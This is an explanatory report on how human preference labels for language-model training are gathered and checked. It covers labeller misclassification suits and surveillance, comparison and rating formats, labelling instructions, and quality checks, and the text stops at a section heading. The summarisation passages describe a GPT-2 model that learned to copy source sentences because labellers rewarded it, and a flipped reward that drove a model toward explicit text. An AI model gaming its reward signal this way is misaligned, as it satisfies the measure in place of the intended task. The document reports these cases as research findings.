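California uses the ABC test to decide whether a worker is an employee. Under the test, a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the person is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. The company must prove all three. A labelling vendor will struggle to show that labelling is outside its usual business, however much freedom it gives people over their hours.

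Scale settled the claims while denying liability. The law firm King & Siegel reports that the court preliminarily approved a $12.5 million fund for people who worked as Scale contributors while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. The firm, which represents employees and is looking for more such clients, reads the settlement as a sign that vendors can't easily pass the test. That is plausible, but companies also settle cases they might win. No judge has decided whether Scale's labellers were employees.

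Two further suits followed within weeks of McKinney's. In one, Outlier workers said they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological support. Glenn Danas, a lawyer at the Clarkson Law Firm, said the material had traumatised many of them. Another former worker, Chloe Agape, sued over wages on 9 May 2025. Gazetteer SF reported that the federal Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale the same day. A few months later, San Francisco's labour office was looking into the company. Scale's spokesperson responded that feedback from contributors was "overwhelmingly positive" and that the company worked to pay them fairly and offer flexible earnings.

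Scale's competitors face similar claims. A proposed class action from May 2025 accuses Surge AI of deliberately misclassifying its annotators and gaining a "major windfall in labor costs", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). The annotators worked on projects for companies including Meta and OpenAI. A year later, a worker sued Mercor in federal court in Texas, alleging that it misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits, according to Koo's *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (2026).

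Mercor has so far responded by asking the judge, in June 2026, to send the dispute to arbitration, according to *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026). In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the court and usually hears workers' claims one at a time, out of public view. If Mercor succeeds, there may never be a public ruling on whether its 30,000 labellers are employees. Neither the Surge case nor the Mercor case has yet led to a reported ruling on that question.

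### Watching labellers work

Freelancers working at home are hard to supervise, and vendors promise clients that the work is confidential and done by humans, so many vendors monitor workers' screens and check their identities. On 27 October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale over its Outlier platform, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* reports that the platform has more than 900,000 freelancers.

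Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, separates three allegations that are easy to run together:

- Trackers connected with companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook receive data while people use Outlier. Researchers counted as many as 19 trackers and said that some records would let someone replay a work session.
- Workers have to prove their identity repeatedly with an official document and a video of their face.
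- Four workers asked for the data that Scale held about them and got no answer.

Scale rejected the complaints the next day. It said that it discloses its practices, that contributors agree to them, and that checks prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and keep payments accurate. It also said that it does not sell contributors' data or use that data to train customers' models. As of early November, no regulator had found that Scale broke the law.

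Scale's own documents confirm that on some projects its software captures the screen about once a minute, or roughly 360 images in a six-hour day. The images can show other browser tabs, private messages and information about third parties. Scale deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and can keep screen video for 90 days. In severe cases, an automated system can suspend an account or withhold pay based on a single image.

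Danas had accused Scale of monitoring "every keystroke". Scale said in an August 2026 notice that its current tool records keystrokes only as they appear on the screen and doesn't record from the webcam or microphone. The notice covers only the screen tool, so it doesn't address the allegation about web trackers.

The legal argument depends partly on consent. Scale publicly stresses that contributors agree to the monitoring, but in its notice it relies on "legitimate interests", a ground in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that requires a company to weigh its needs against people's rights. This is probably the safer ground for Scale, because labellers who refuse the monitoring can stay on Outlier but can't do paid work on projects that require it, and consent under that pressure may not count as freely given. The regulators will have to decide whether taking a picture every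 minute is more than is needed to prevent fraud.

Collecting workers' personal data also creates a risk that it will be exposed. After the breach at Mercor in March 2026, workers and others brought at least seven class actions within weeks, according to *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026).

### How labellers organise

Freelancers who never meet have trouble bargaining, and most can't organize a strike that buyers would notice. Workers on MTurk began by sharing information through Turkopticon, a worker-run group that collected reviews of requesters so workers could avoid those who rejected work unfairly. Turkopticon also published guidelines for academic researchers, and in 2022 it petitioned Amazon to end the harm from mass rejections, in which a requester refuses a whole batch of finished work.

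Kauffman, who became an organiser there in 2020, describes other problems that members reported. Faulty algorithms suspended accounts, and security rules could ban people who shared an internet address, including relatives who lived together. Organisers met Amazon's teams and proposed fixes, but could not make Amazon adopt them.

Rojas reports on newer campaigns in countries from Kenya to Colombia. In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union has brought some data workers into an established union. It wants AI companies and their contractors to let workers organise and bargain without fear of breaching confidentiality agreements. This demand matters more for labelling than for most jobs, because workers who may not say what project they are on can hardly compare their pay with others'. Most of the workers in Dzieza's feature asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

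### The rules for buyers in December 2026

No single law covers a company that buys labels around the world. Kauffman notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal framework for data work, so a buyer or vendor has to deal with general employment law and with state tests such as California's. European data protection law applies to freelancers as well as employees, so noyb could bring its complaints without first settling who employs Outlier's workers.

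The largest change is the EU's Platform Work Directive. Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains that the directive introduces a rebuttable presumption of employment and stricter requirements for automated monitoring and decisions. If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the platform must prove that the person is self-employed. Platforms must also consult workers about significant changes and declare the work to the authorities, according to Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms and Individuals Working for Them* (2024). The directive covers work done in the EU even when the platform is based elsewhere.

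The directive has been in force since 1 December 2024, but member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing it. An EU directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. A labeller in Hungary, for example, generally needs a Hungarian law to rely on against a vendor, and CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported no sign of steps towards passing one. Buyers with labellers in several EU countries therefore can't assume that the same rule applied in all of them the day after the deadline.

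On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted a global treaty, Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy. The vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed its provisions on pay, safety, social security, management by algorithm and correct classification of workers. Eurofound (2026) notes that the convention applies to both employees and the self-employed, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs it addresses.

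The treaty does not yet bind any buyer. Garcia (2026), in *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*, points out that countries have to ratify it and put it into their own law. ILO conventions usually take effect a year after two countries have ratified them, so this one could not be in force before mid-2027. It is still useful as a checklist for a contract, because it covers labellers whatever the vendor calls them.

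### Do better terms produce better labels?

Advocates for labellers often argue that fair treatment also improves the data, which would give buyers a self-interested reason to provide it. Huang and colleagues surveyed MTurk workers about this, paying $2.50 for about ten minutes. They received 207 responses in a week and dropped 59 as spam or incomplete.

The respondents' minimum acceptable pay was $13.72 an hour on average, with a median of $12. They would refuse tasks that paid less than their minimum, so low pay affects who does the labelling before it affects how they work. Higher pay would make 49.3% try harder, by their own account, and 73.0% said bonuses would. Several trusted bonuses only from requesters with a good reputation, because a requester can promise a bonus and never send it.

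Very high pay can backfire. One worker explained that people rush through well-paid tasks to finish as many as they can before others take the rest. Huang and colleagues recommend paying around $15 an hour and spending any extra on bonuses. Workers rush because they are competing for a limited batch, so a buyer could prevent this by reserving a fixed number of tasks for each person. The finding is a reason to be careful with high fees on an open marketplace, but only a weak reason against paying a small, chosen team well.

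Other terms also seem to matter. When asked what affects their effort, 40.1% of workers named the requester's record of approving work. Rules meant to make workers take more care often failed. When a task had a minimum time, 41.5% said they spent the extra minutes on something else. When a question about sentiment or opinion was confusing, 69.1% wanted to know its purpose, which vendors can withhold by keeping their clients secret. If a question invaded their privacy, 79.6% said they would answer untruthfully. More than half answered untruthfully about their age, which is a problem for any developer who wants to know whose preferences it has collected.

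Time limits may harm accuracy more directly. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers who were given an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the work accurately. About 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

These surveys report what workers say about their own effort. They did not measure whether better-paid answers were more accurate, and workers have an obvious reason to say that higher pay would improve their work. An older experiment, however, did compare pay with quality. *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009) varied the pay for sorting images and solving word puzzles on MTurk, and found that people who were paid more did more tasks but did them no better.

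But those tasks had right answers and took little reading. Pay could matter more for a comparison of two long answers, where labellers can save time by skimming both and picking the one that looks better. A developer could test this by giving the same comparisons to randomly chosen groups of labellers on different rates, time limits and rejection rules, and including pairs in which one answer contains an error that only a careful reader would notice. Until someone runs that experiment, the case for giving labellers enough time and training is stronger than the case that a higher wage alone makes labels more accurate, though the argument for a living wage doesn't depend on the result.

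## Writing the question and the instructions

A labeller with decent pay and enough time can still answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. "Which of these is better?" doesn't specify better for whom, at what, or by how much, so labellers decide for themselves. The format of the task settles some of these points, and written instructions can settle others.

### Comparison or rating

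Ratings have other problems besides inconsistency between labellers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes two that OpenAI met when it tried a scale from 1 to 10. When most scores fall on 7 or 8, a labeller can pass a quality check just by giving those scores. Scores also drifted during training because labellers adjusted to the model's changing output, so the same score meant different things at different stages.

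A later experiment at NVIDIA was more favourable to ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had labellers from Scale AI rate both answers in each pair on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then choose between the two and mark their choice as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained separate reward models on the ratings and on about 7,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0, almost the same as the 92.7 scored by the best model trained only on comparisons.

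The comparison model kept up only because it used the strength of each preference. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which treats every choice alike, scored 91.5. The better version multiplies the training penalty by the strength $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3:

$$\text{penalty} = -m \log P(\text{chosen answer preferred to rejected answer})$$

A "much better" rating therefore counts as much as three "slightly better" ratings. In 2022, Anthropic counted all the choices it kept equally, which may have thrown away useful information.

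Ratings and comparisons also each captured information the other missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, labellers consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Training the ratings model further on the comparisons raised the score to 93.7, and another adjustment raised it to 94.1. Labellers rated both answers just before comparing them, so doing the ratings probably improved the comparisons. The gap between the two formats might have been wider if separate groups of labellers had done each task.

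Ratings also have an advantage outside RLHF. A developer who wants to remove every poor answer from a dataset needs scores that are meaningful on their own. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the ratings model's scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best comparison model's scores ran from −33.5 to about 2.7 and were meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

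### Two outputs or several

Reading a long prompt takes time, so it is efficient to have each labeller judge several outputs for the same prompt. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four outputs. InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine.

A labeller who ranks nine answers supplies 36 comparisons, but they aren't all independent. If she puts A above B and B above C, then A must be above C. Thirty-six independent two-way choices could turn out in about 69 billion ways, while nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking holds at most as much information as 18 or 19 independent choices. Misreading one answer can also make her get eight comparisons wrong.

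Ouyang and colleagues ran into trouble when they shuffled all the comparisons together. Each answer could turn up in as many as eight separate training steps, and the reward model overfitted, fitting the details of its training examples at the expense of new ones, within a single pass through the data. They solved this by keeping all the comparisons from a prompt in one step and averaging their penalties. For a prompt with $K$ ranked answers,

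$$\text{penalty} = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum \log P(\text{higher-ranked answer preferred to lower-ranked})$$

where the sum runs over every pair. The division matters because a prompt with nine answers would otherwise count six times as much as one with four, a problem that Lambert also points out. The method saves computing too, since the reward model scores each answer once instead of once per comparison.

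For Llama 2, Meta showed labellers two answers at a time instead of asking them to rank several, mainly so that the same effort would cover more varied prompts. Ranking makes most sense for a long text with short outputs, such as a news article and its summaries, because the labeller reads the long text only once. With a short question and long answers, ranking saves little reading, and the labeller has to keep all the answers in mind.

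### Whether to allow ties

InstructGPT's labelling interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, which spared labellers from guessing, but OpenAI dropped the tied pairs when it trained the reward model. A tie suggests that the two answers should get equal scores, so a developer could instead keep the tied pairs and train the reward model towards that target.

Wang and colleagues barred ties to discourage labellers from avoiding a choice and to make them look closely for small differences. Labellers could decline to choose only by marking both answers as too bad to compare. Ties still occurred because three to five people judged most pairs and some disagreed. In 22% of cases the judgements averaged roughly zero, as when two people slightly preferred one answer and a third slightly preferred the other. The researchers left those pairs out of training.

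Forced choices may also let irrelevant details, such as the order of the answers, affect the labels. Labellers preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and the imbalance was especially large among slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that labellers favoured the answer they read last. If labellers do favour the last answer, shuffling the order stops this from helping one model, but it still adds noise to the labels.

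Close calls become more common as models improve, and each one costs the buyer as much as any other comparison but provides less information. For Llama 2, Meta's labellers graded each preference on four levels, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure". Over 14 weekly batches, the share of pairs at the bottom level rose sharply and the share at the top fell, because the model was increasingly offering two good answers. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted 80.7% of labellers' choices at the top level but only 54.7% at the bottom, where random guessing would get 50%.

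Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones, but that including them was better than leaving them out.

### One verdict or separate criteria

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make methamphetamine. A detailed, correct recipe is the most helpful answer and also the most harmful. Two labellers can agree on what each answer contains and still disagree about which is better, because one puts more weight on safety.

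Asking about each quality separately reduces this disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), pairs of crowdworkers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, compared with 61.65% when they gave one combined verdict.

Judging a single quality can also mean answering several questions. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a first fortnight in which labellers judged whether answers were safe and ranked them in a single step. The labellers and the researchers disagreed badly about what made an answer to a harmful question harmless. They differed over whether a factual error made an answer unsafe, and over how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. Much of the ranking data was unusable.

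The team replaced the broad question with a check for 14 kinds of harm, including privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category, given the question it was answering. Labellers then ranked the answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between researchers and labellers rose by about 15% in quality tests. Some of this increase may have come from practice, since the team compared an earlier period with a later one instead of two groups working at the same time.

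The change also helped with some judgements more than others. In the finished dataset, crowdworkers agreed with each other on 81.68% of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but on only 62.39% of the helpfulness rankings and 60.91% of the harmlessness rankings. A list of harms makes it easier to decide whether an answer is safe, but it helps less with comparing two answers that are both safe or both unsafe.

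The new instructions also settled questions on which reasonable people disagree. They classed strong opinions on political subjects as unsafe, and told labellers to ignore factual errors unless these concerned safety, law or morality. One example answer, marked safe, wrongly said that Ukraine had held a presidential election on 6 January 2021. So part of the agreement came from labellers accepting the researchers' policy.

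When annotators judge each criterion separately, the developer has to decide how much each one counts. *Safe RLHF* sets the balance between helpfulness and safety during training, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each. Using separate criteria is more work than using one verdict, but the developer can change the balance without buying new labels. But more criteria don't always make a better reward model. Wang and colleagues' reward model scored 92.4 when trained on all five of their ratings, slightly below the 93.0 it scored when trained on helpfulness alone.

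### Detailed rules or the labeller's own judgement

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave labellers few rules and largely let them use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In the conversations meant to expose bad behaviour, labellers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, so Anthropic had to treat the chosen reply as the worse one.

OpenAI gave its labellers much more written guidance. Its instructions for the final tests of InstructGPT defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", with examples for each. Helpful answers were to address the question a person meant to ask, even if they asked it badly, and not assume that "football" means the American game. When the three criteria conflicted, labellers were normally to put truth and harmlessness first, but could favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful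 or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as giving medical advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on labels that put helpfulness to the user first, but tested it on labels that followed a different rule. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that putting safety first in training would have required hard design decisions, such as when the model should refuse. Someone using the dataset could easily miss the mismatch if it recorded only which answer won.

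OpenAI also stopped asking its labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful". They could not answer this well because they had to guess how a customer would eventually use the output. OpenAI asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. All 19 labellers who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear.

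A rule for labellers can strongly affect the model, as OpenAI learned by accident in the 2019 project. Labellers were choosing cheerful continuations of stories and were instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A programming error then reversed the reward while the researchers were asleep, so training rewarded the text labellers liked least. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

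Detailed rules suit a developer who has a definite policy and wants labellers to apply it. They work less well when the developer wants to learn what a varied group of people like, because the labels then partly reflect the rules rather than the labellers' own preferences.

### The model that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues also used their method to train GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers from Scale AI read a text and picked the best of four summaries. In a few lines of instructions, the researchers told them that a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that was not in the text. The researchers also supplied about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves.

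After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. It usually skipped greetings and other preamble when choosing what to copy. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

The researchers also tried a program that uses the first three sentences of a text as its summary. Labellers preferred its output to the human-written summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. They also preferred it to the summaries from the model trained on 60,000 of their own judgements, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

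One of two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, so training reinforced copying. In a check of 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

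The researchers did not think this could explain why labellers also ranked copied sentences above summaries written by people. Their other explanation is that copying is quick to check. A labeller can see almost at once that a sentence appears in the source, whereas checking a paraphrase means understanding both texts, so people who looked mainly for copying could work fast. The researchers inferred this from the results and did not watch anyone label. They also blamed their system for sending new labels into training continuously, which made poor work hard to catch in time.

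Asking more people would not have exposed the problem, because a habit that most labellers share shows up even more often in majority votes. The 96% and 84% figures already came from majority votes among three labellers. If each labeller has an 80% chance of picking the copied summary, a majority of three will pick it about 90% of the time and a majority of eleven about 99% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues warn that averaging more labels does not solve every problem with an ambiguous task. Even an honest, careful labeller has to weigh clumsy grammar in one summary against a missing fact in another. The researchers themselves picked the same summary out of four only about 60% of the time. They recommend asking for something less ambiguous where possible, such as a description of a summary's faults or a correction. Two labellers who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that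 both faults are real.

### How OpenAI retrained its labellers

OpenAI changed the procedure for its next summarisation project, in 2020. The researchers began by doing many comparisons themselves. They hired a few labellers to do the same, discussed the disagreements and then drafted instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the post's purpose, concision and matching the post's style.

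New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers paid labellers by the hour and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

Before reading the original post, labellers had to write down what they thought each of the two summaries meant, so that they would have the same trouble understanding it as its intended reader. Suppose a summary consists of one copied sentence, "She said no again, so now I'm stuck with both tickets." A labeller who had already read the post would know who she is and what the tickets are for, and might not notice that the summary leaves this out. After writing down their interpretations, labellers read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

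The researchers kept talking with labellers after their training ended. They answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls. They also sent out comparisons in large batches instead of feeding labels into the model's training continuously, so they had time to look at the labellers' work.

On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The 2019 figures are not directly comparable because those labellers chose among four summaries. The change in results on Reddit posts is more telling. In 2019, labellers almost always chose a post's first three sentences, but now programs that simply copied text did poorly. The researchers had filtered the posts differently, but the reversal is so large that the new procedure probably explains much of it.

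It is harder to say how much the new labels improved the model, because Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models and started from ones already trained to imitate human-written summaries. In 2019, starting from such a model cut whole-sentence copying to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news, even with the old labelling procedure.

Labellers were sometimes right to prefer copied text. On news articles, the retrained labellers still preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written summaries, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked by hand. News stories tend to put the main facts at the top. Without the manual check, the researchers might have rewritten their instructions to penalise copying everywhere, and taught the labellers to reject some good summaries.

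## Checking whether the labels can be trusted

A labeller may click at random, misunderstand the instructions or hand the work to a chatbot, and the resulting labels will look the same as careful ones. Most comparisons have no answer key, so developers rely on indirect checks. A labeller can pass all of these checks and still give poor labels.

### Tests before the work begins

In a qualification test, candidates do a sample of the work, and the developer admits those whose answers match its own. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, gave a strict qualification test to 200 MTurk workers, who all had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The workers studied six qualities of a good summary, then judged three summaries on each quality. Only 26 passed an attention check and made at most one mistake. Those 26 could then take an endurance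 test, which involved scoring 40 more summaries in about an hour, and 12 finished it.

The search cost $514, or about $43 for each worker found. Rejected candidates bore some of the cost too, because the first test paid $2 an hour by the researchers' figures.

The test found people who judged alike. On a later task, eight of the 12 scored 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. By comparison, 276 unscreened workers scored 0.08. But when Zhang and colleagues compared the screened workers' scores with experts' on 50 questions, the correlation was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. That interval is too wide to show whether the workers were good or bad judges, and nobody had yet shown that the answers they agreed on were right.

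Labelers' judgments can also change after they pass a screening test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift in labels over time as a common source of error and suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits to address it.

### Gold questions and repeated questions

A gold question is a comparison that the developer has already answered and mixed in with the real work. Gold questions easily catch random clicking, but it is hard to write ones that test judgement. Suppose a developer uses ordinary comparisons as gold questions and requires labellers to match its answers on at least 8 of 10. Someone clicking at random would pass about 5% of the time. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. A labeller with that rate of agreement would fail this test about 41% of the time.

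The developer can fail fewer good labellers by testing them only on pairs where nearly everyone agrees. These pairs are easy, so the check measures whether people are paying attention and reveals little about how they handle pairs that are hard to judge.

Repeating questions requires no answer key, because each labeller's answers are checked against their own earlier ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, until each labeller has seen 15 to 20 repeats. For 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to the $5,000 cost.

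Repeating twenty comparisons gives only a rough measure of a labeller's consistency. Someone clicking at random would make the same choice on 14 or more of them about 6% of the time. A labeller with a weak but real preference can also look unreliable. If she picks one answer three times out of four, she will make the same choice twice only 62.5% of the time. A labeller who always picks the longer answer will pass the check perfectly, and swapping the order of the two answers won't expose her, though it does expose people who always click on the left.

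### Attention checks, time limits and MTurk's decline

An attention check is an item with one right answer for anyone who reads it, such as an instruction in the middle of a task to select the second option. For *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?* (2023), Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues ran almost the same survey about social media four times, always with US workers who had a 95% approval rate. This let them see how well such checks worked. Each time, they discarded responses with too many faults, such as nonsense answers, skipped questions or wrong answers to reading questions.

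| Survey date | Responses | Unusable |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 250 | 2.4% |
| April 2018 | 500 | 5.2% |
| February 2019 | 500 | 12.4% |
| June 2022 | 250 | 88.8% |

One reading question asked where Greg and Homer, two people mentioned in the survey, worked. The survey named their company, Xiblix, four times, but in 2022 at least 17 people gave answers from *The Simpsons*, such as Kwik-E-Mart, apparently because they had typed the question into a search engine. Marshall and colleagues concluded that most unusable responses came from people with limited English who were trying to do the job, and few came from cheats.

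Of the 222 responses the researchers discarded that year, 69 had correct answers to both reading questions. If they had relied on those two questions alone, they would have kept 95 responses, and 73% of them would have been bad.

Minimum completion times did no better. The researchers treated any survey finished in under six and a half minutes as suspicious. Five accounts all gave the odd answer "women" when asked what job Susie was looking for (she was a journalist), so one person or a small group had probably filled in all five surveys. Their times ranged from under five minutes to 38, and three of the five took long enough to pass the check. Workers know that requesters reject fast work, so some hold a finished task open before submitting it.

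Zhang and colleagues likewise found that excluding workers who spent less than the expected reading time hardly changed agreement among unscreened workers. Timing was more useful for investigating one screened worker who disagreed with everyone else. This person had scored most articles faster than people usually read them, and removing that worker raised the group's alpha from 0.40 to 0.45.

The decline affected clicks as well as written answers. The survey asked people to rate their agreement with 25 statements on a seven-point scale. The average ratings for the most and least popular statements were 4.23 points apart in 2013, but 0.65 apart in the uncleaned 2022 data, because people mildly agreed with everything. A labeller who responded to comparisons this way would provide no information about which answers were better.

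Still, the 88.8% figure comes from one batch of 250 on one Monday afternoon, in a survey that required people to write fluently about American social media. It isn't an estimate of how many preference labels from MTurk were bad in 2022. Anthropic was collecting comparisons on the site around that time, but from workers who had a stronger qualification and whose conversations the researchers had read, so poor English would have been obvious.

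### Labellers who use chatbots

By 2023, workers could produce fluent text more easily by using a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of the MTurk workers on their task had done so. The workers condensed the abstract of a medical research paper into about 100 words for $1. The study analysed 46 summaries by 44 workers.

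To identify AI text, the researchers trained a detector on 320 summaries by ChatGPT and on human summaries from a study published in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The detector gave 21 of the new summaries (46%) a better than even chance of being synthetic, and 15 of them (33%) at least a 98% chance. With so few summaries, the confidence intervals are wide, from 20% to 45% for the lower estimate and from 31% to 61% for the higher one.

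Records of workers' keystrokes supported the result. Five workers typed their whole summary, and the detector classed all five summaries as human-written. Thirteen summaries involved pasting but shared little text with the original abstract, and the detector flagged ten of them.

Veselovsky and colleagues picked a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, and they say it is unclear whether the result extends to other work. The Next Web overstated the finding when it reported that up to 46% of MTurk's workers use AI to complete their jobs. To use a chatbot to choose between two goldfish poems, a labeller would have to copy both into it and ask which is better, which takes longer than guessing. Labellers have more reason to use one when the answers run to several pages, or when they also have to write prompts or explain their choices. I expect less chatbot use on short comparisons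 than on summaries, but I am guessing from the incentives, and no measurement supports this.

A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), again used summaries and estimated that around 30% of workers used a language model when nobody had told them whether they could. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Any buyer can take these cheap measures, but roughly one worker in seven would still use a model.

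Detecting chatbot use is harder for preference labels than for summaries, because a click contains no text to analyse. Even with summaries, GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, recognised only six of ten that Veselovsky and colleagues had made with ChatGPT. Their own detector was 99% accurate in tests, but they had built it for one task and one chatbot. A vendor can look for copying and pasting, or for a chatbot in its screen captures, but this reduces privacy, which noyb has complained about. It could also look for people whose choices match a particular model's unusually often, but this would also catch honest labellers who happen to make similar choices.

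If several labellers consult the same chatbot, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Their labels would then look better on the usual measure of quality, which is how often labellers agree.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers measure the agreement rate by having several people label the same comparisons, and often by labelling some themselves as a spot check. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues completed about 100 comparisons that every labeller also had to do. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, 10% to 20% of each labeller's comparisons came from a shared pool, and the researchers could show labellers the cases where they had disagreed.

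Two people who click at random on a pair of answers will agree half the time, so a rate of 73% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate that chance would produce. Suppose two labellers each choose the left answer half the time. By chance, both would choose left on 25% of comparisons and both would choose right on another 25%, so $p_e$ is 0.5. If they actually agree on 73%, then

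$$\kappa = \frac{0.73 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.46$$

They have achieved 46% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one option is much more common. If two labellers each mark 90% of answers as safe, they would agree on 82% by chance alone, so 82% agreement gives a kappa of zero. If each marked half the answers as safe, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.64. Kappa also depends on the number of options. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024), two researchers sorted 100 of a fact-checking system's verdicts into three categories and agreed on 70%, for a kappa of 0.51. With two equally common options, 73% agreement would give a kappa of 0.46.

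The kappas in this table are calculated on the assumption that labellers chose each side equally often. They are only approximate for WebGPT because its labellers could also rate the two answers as tied.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate | Kappa | What they were judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | 0.26 | about 320 pairs of chat replies |
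| WebGPT, 2021 | researchers with labellers | 74% | 0.48 | long answers with references |
| WebGPT, 2021 | labellers with each other | 73% | 0.46 | long answers with references |
| OpenAI's summaries, 2020 | labellers with researchers | 77% | 0.54 | summaries from one small model |
| OpenAI's summaries, 2020 | researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 | summaries from one small model |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | labellers who supplied training data, with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 | answers to varied prompts |
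| InstructGPT, 2022 | new, unscreened labellers with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 | answers to varied prompts |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the projects, partly because the projects treat ties differently. OpenAI's summarisation team left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent, while Nakano and colleagues counted a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement. If two people make the same choice on 64 of 100 comparisons, make opposite choices on 16, and on the other 20 one calls a tie and the other makes a choice, the first method gives 80% agreement and the second gives 74%.

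The difficulty of the comparisons affects agreement even more. In the summarisation project, agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest ones. A developer could raise its agreement rate by ten points just by choosing pairs with a bigger gap in quality.

Researchers' own labels aren't a firm standard either. OpenAI's researchers often disagreed with each other, so a labeller who failed a spot check by one researcher might have passed with another. Their agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, but that figure doesn't show whether discussion corrected careless readings or led everyone to adopt the same taste.

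### When agreement comes too easily

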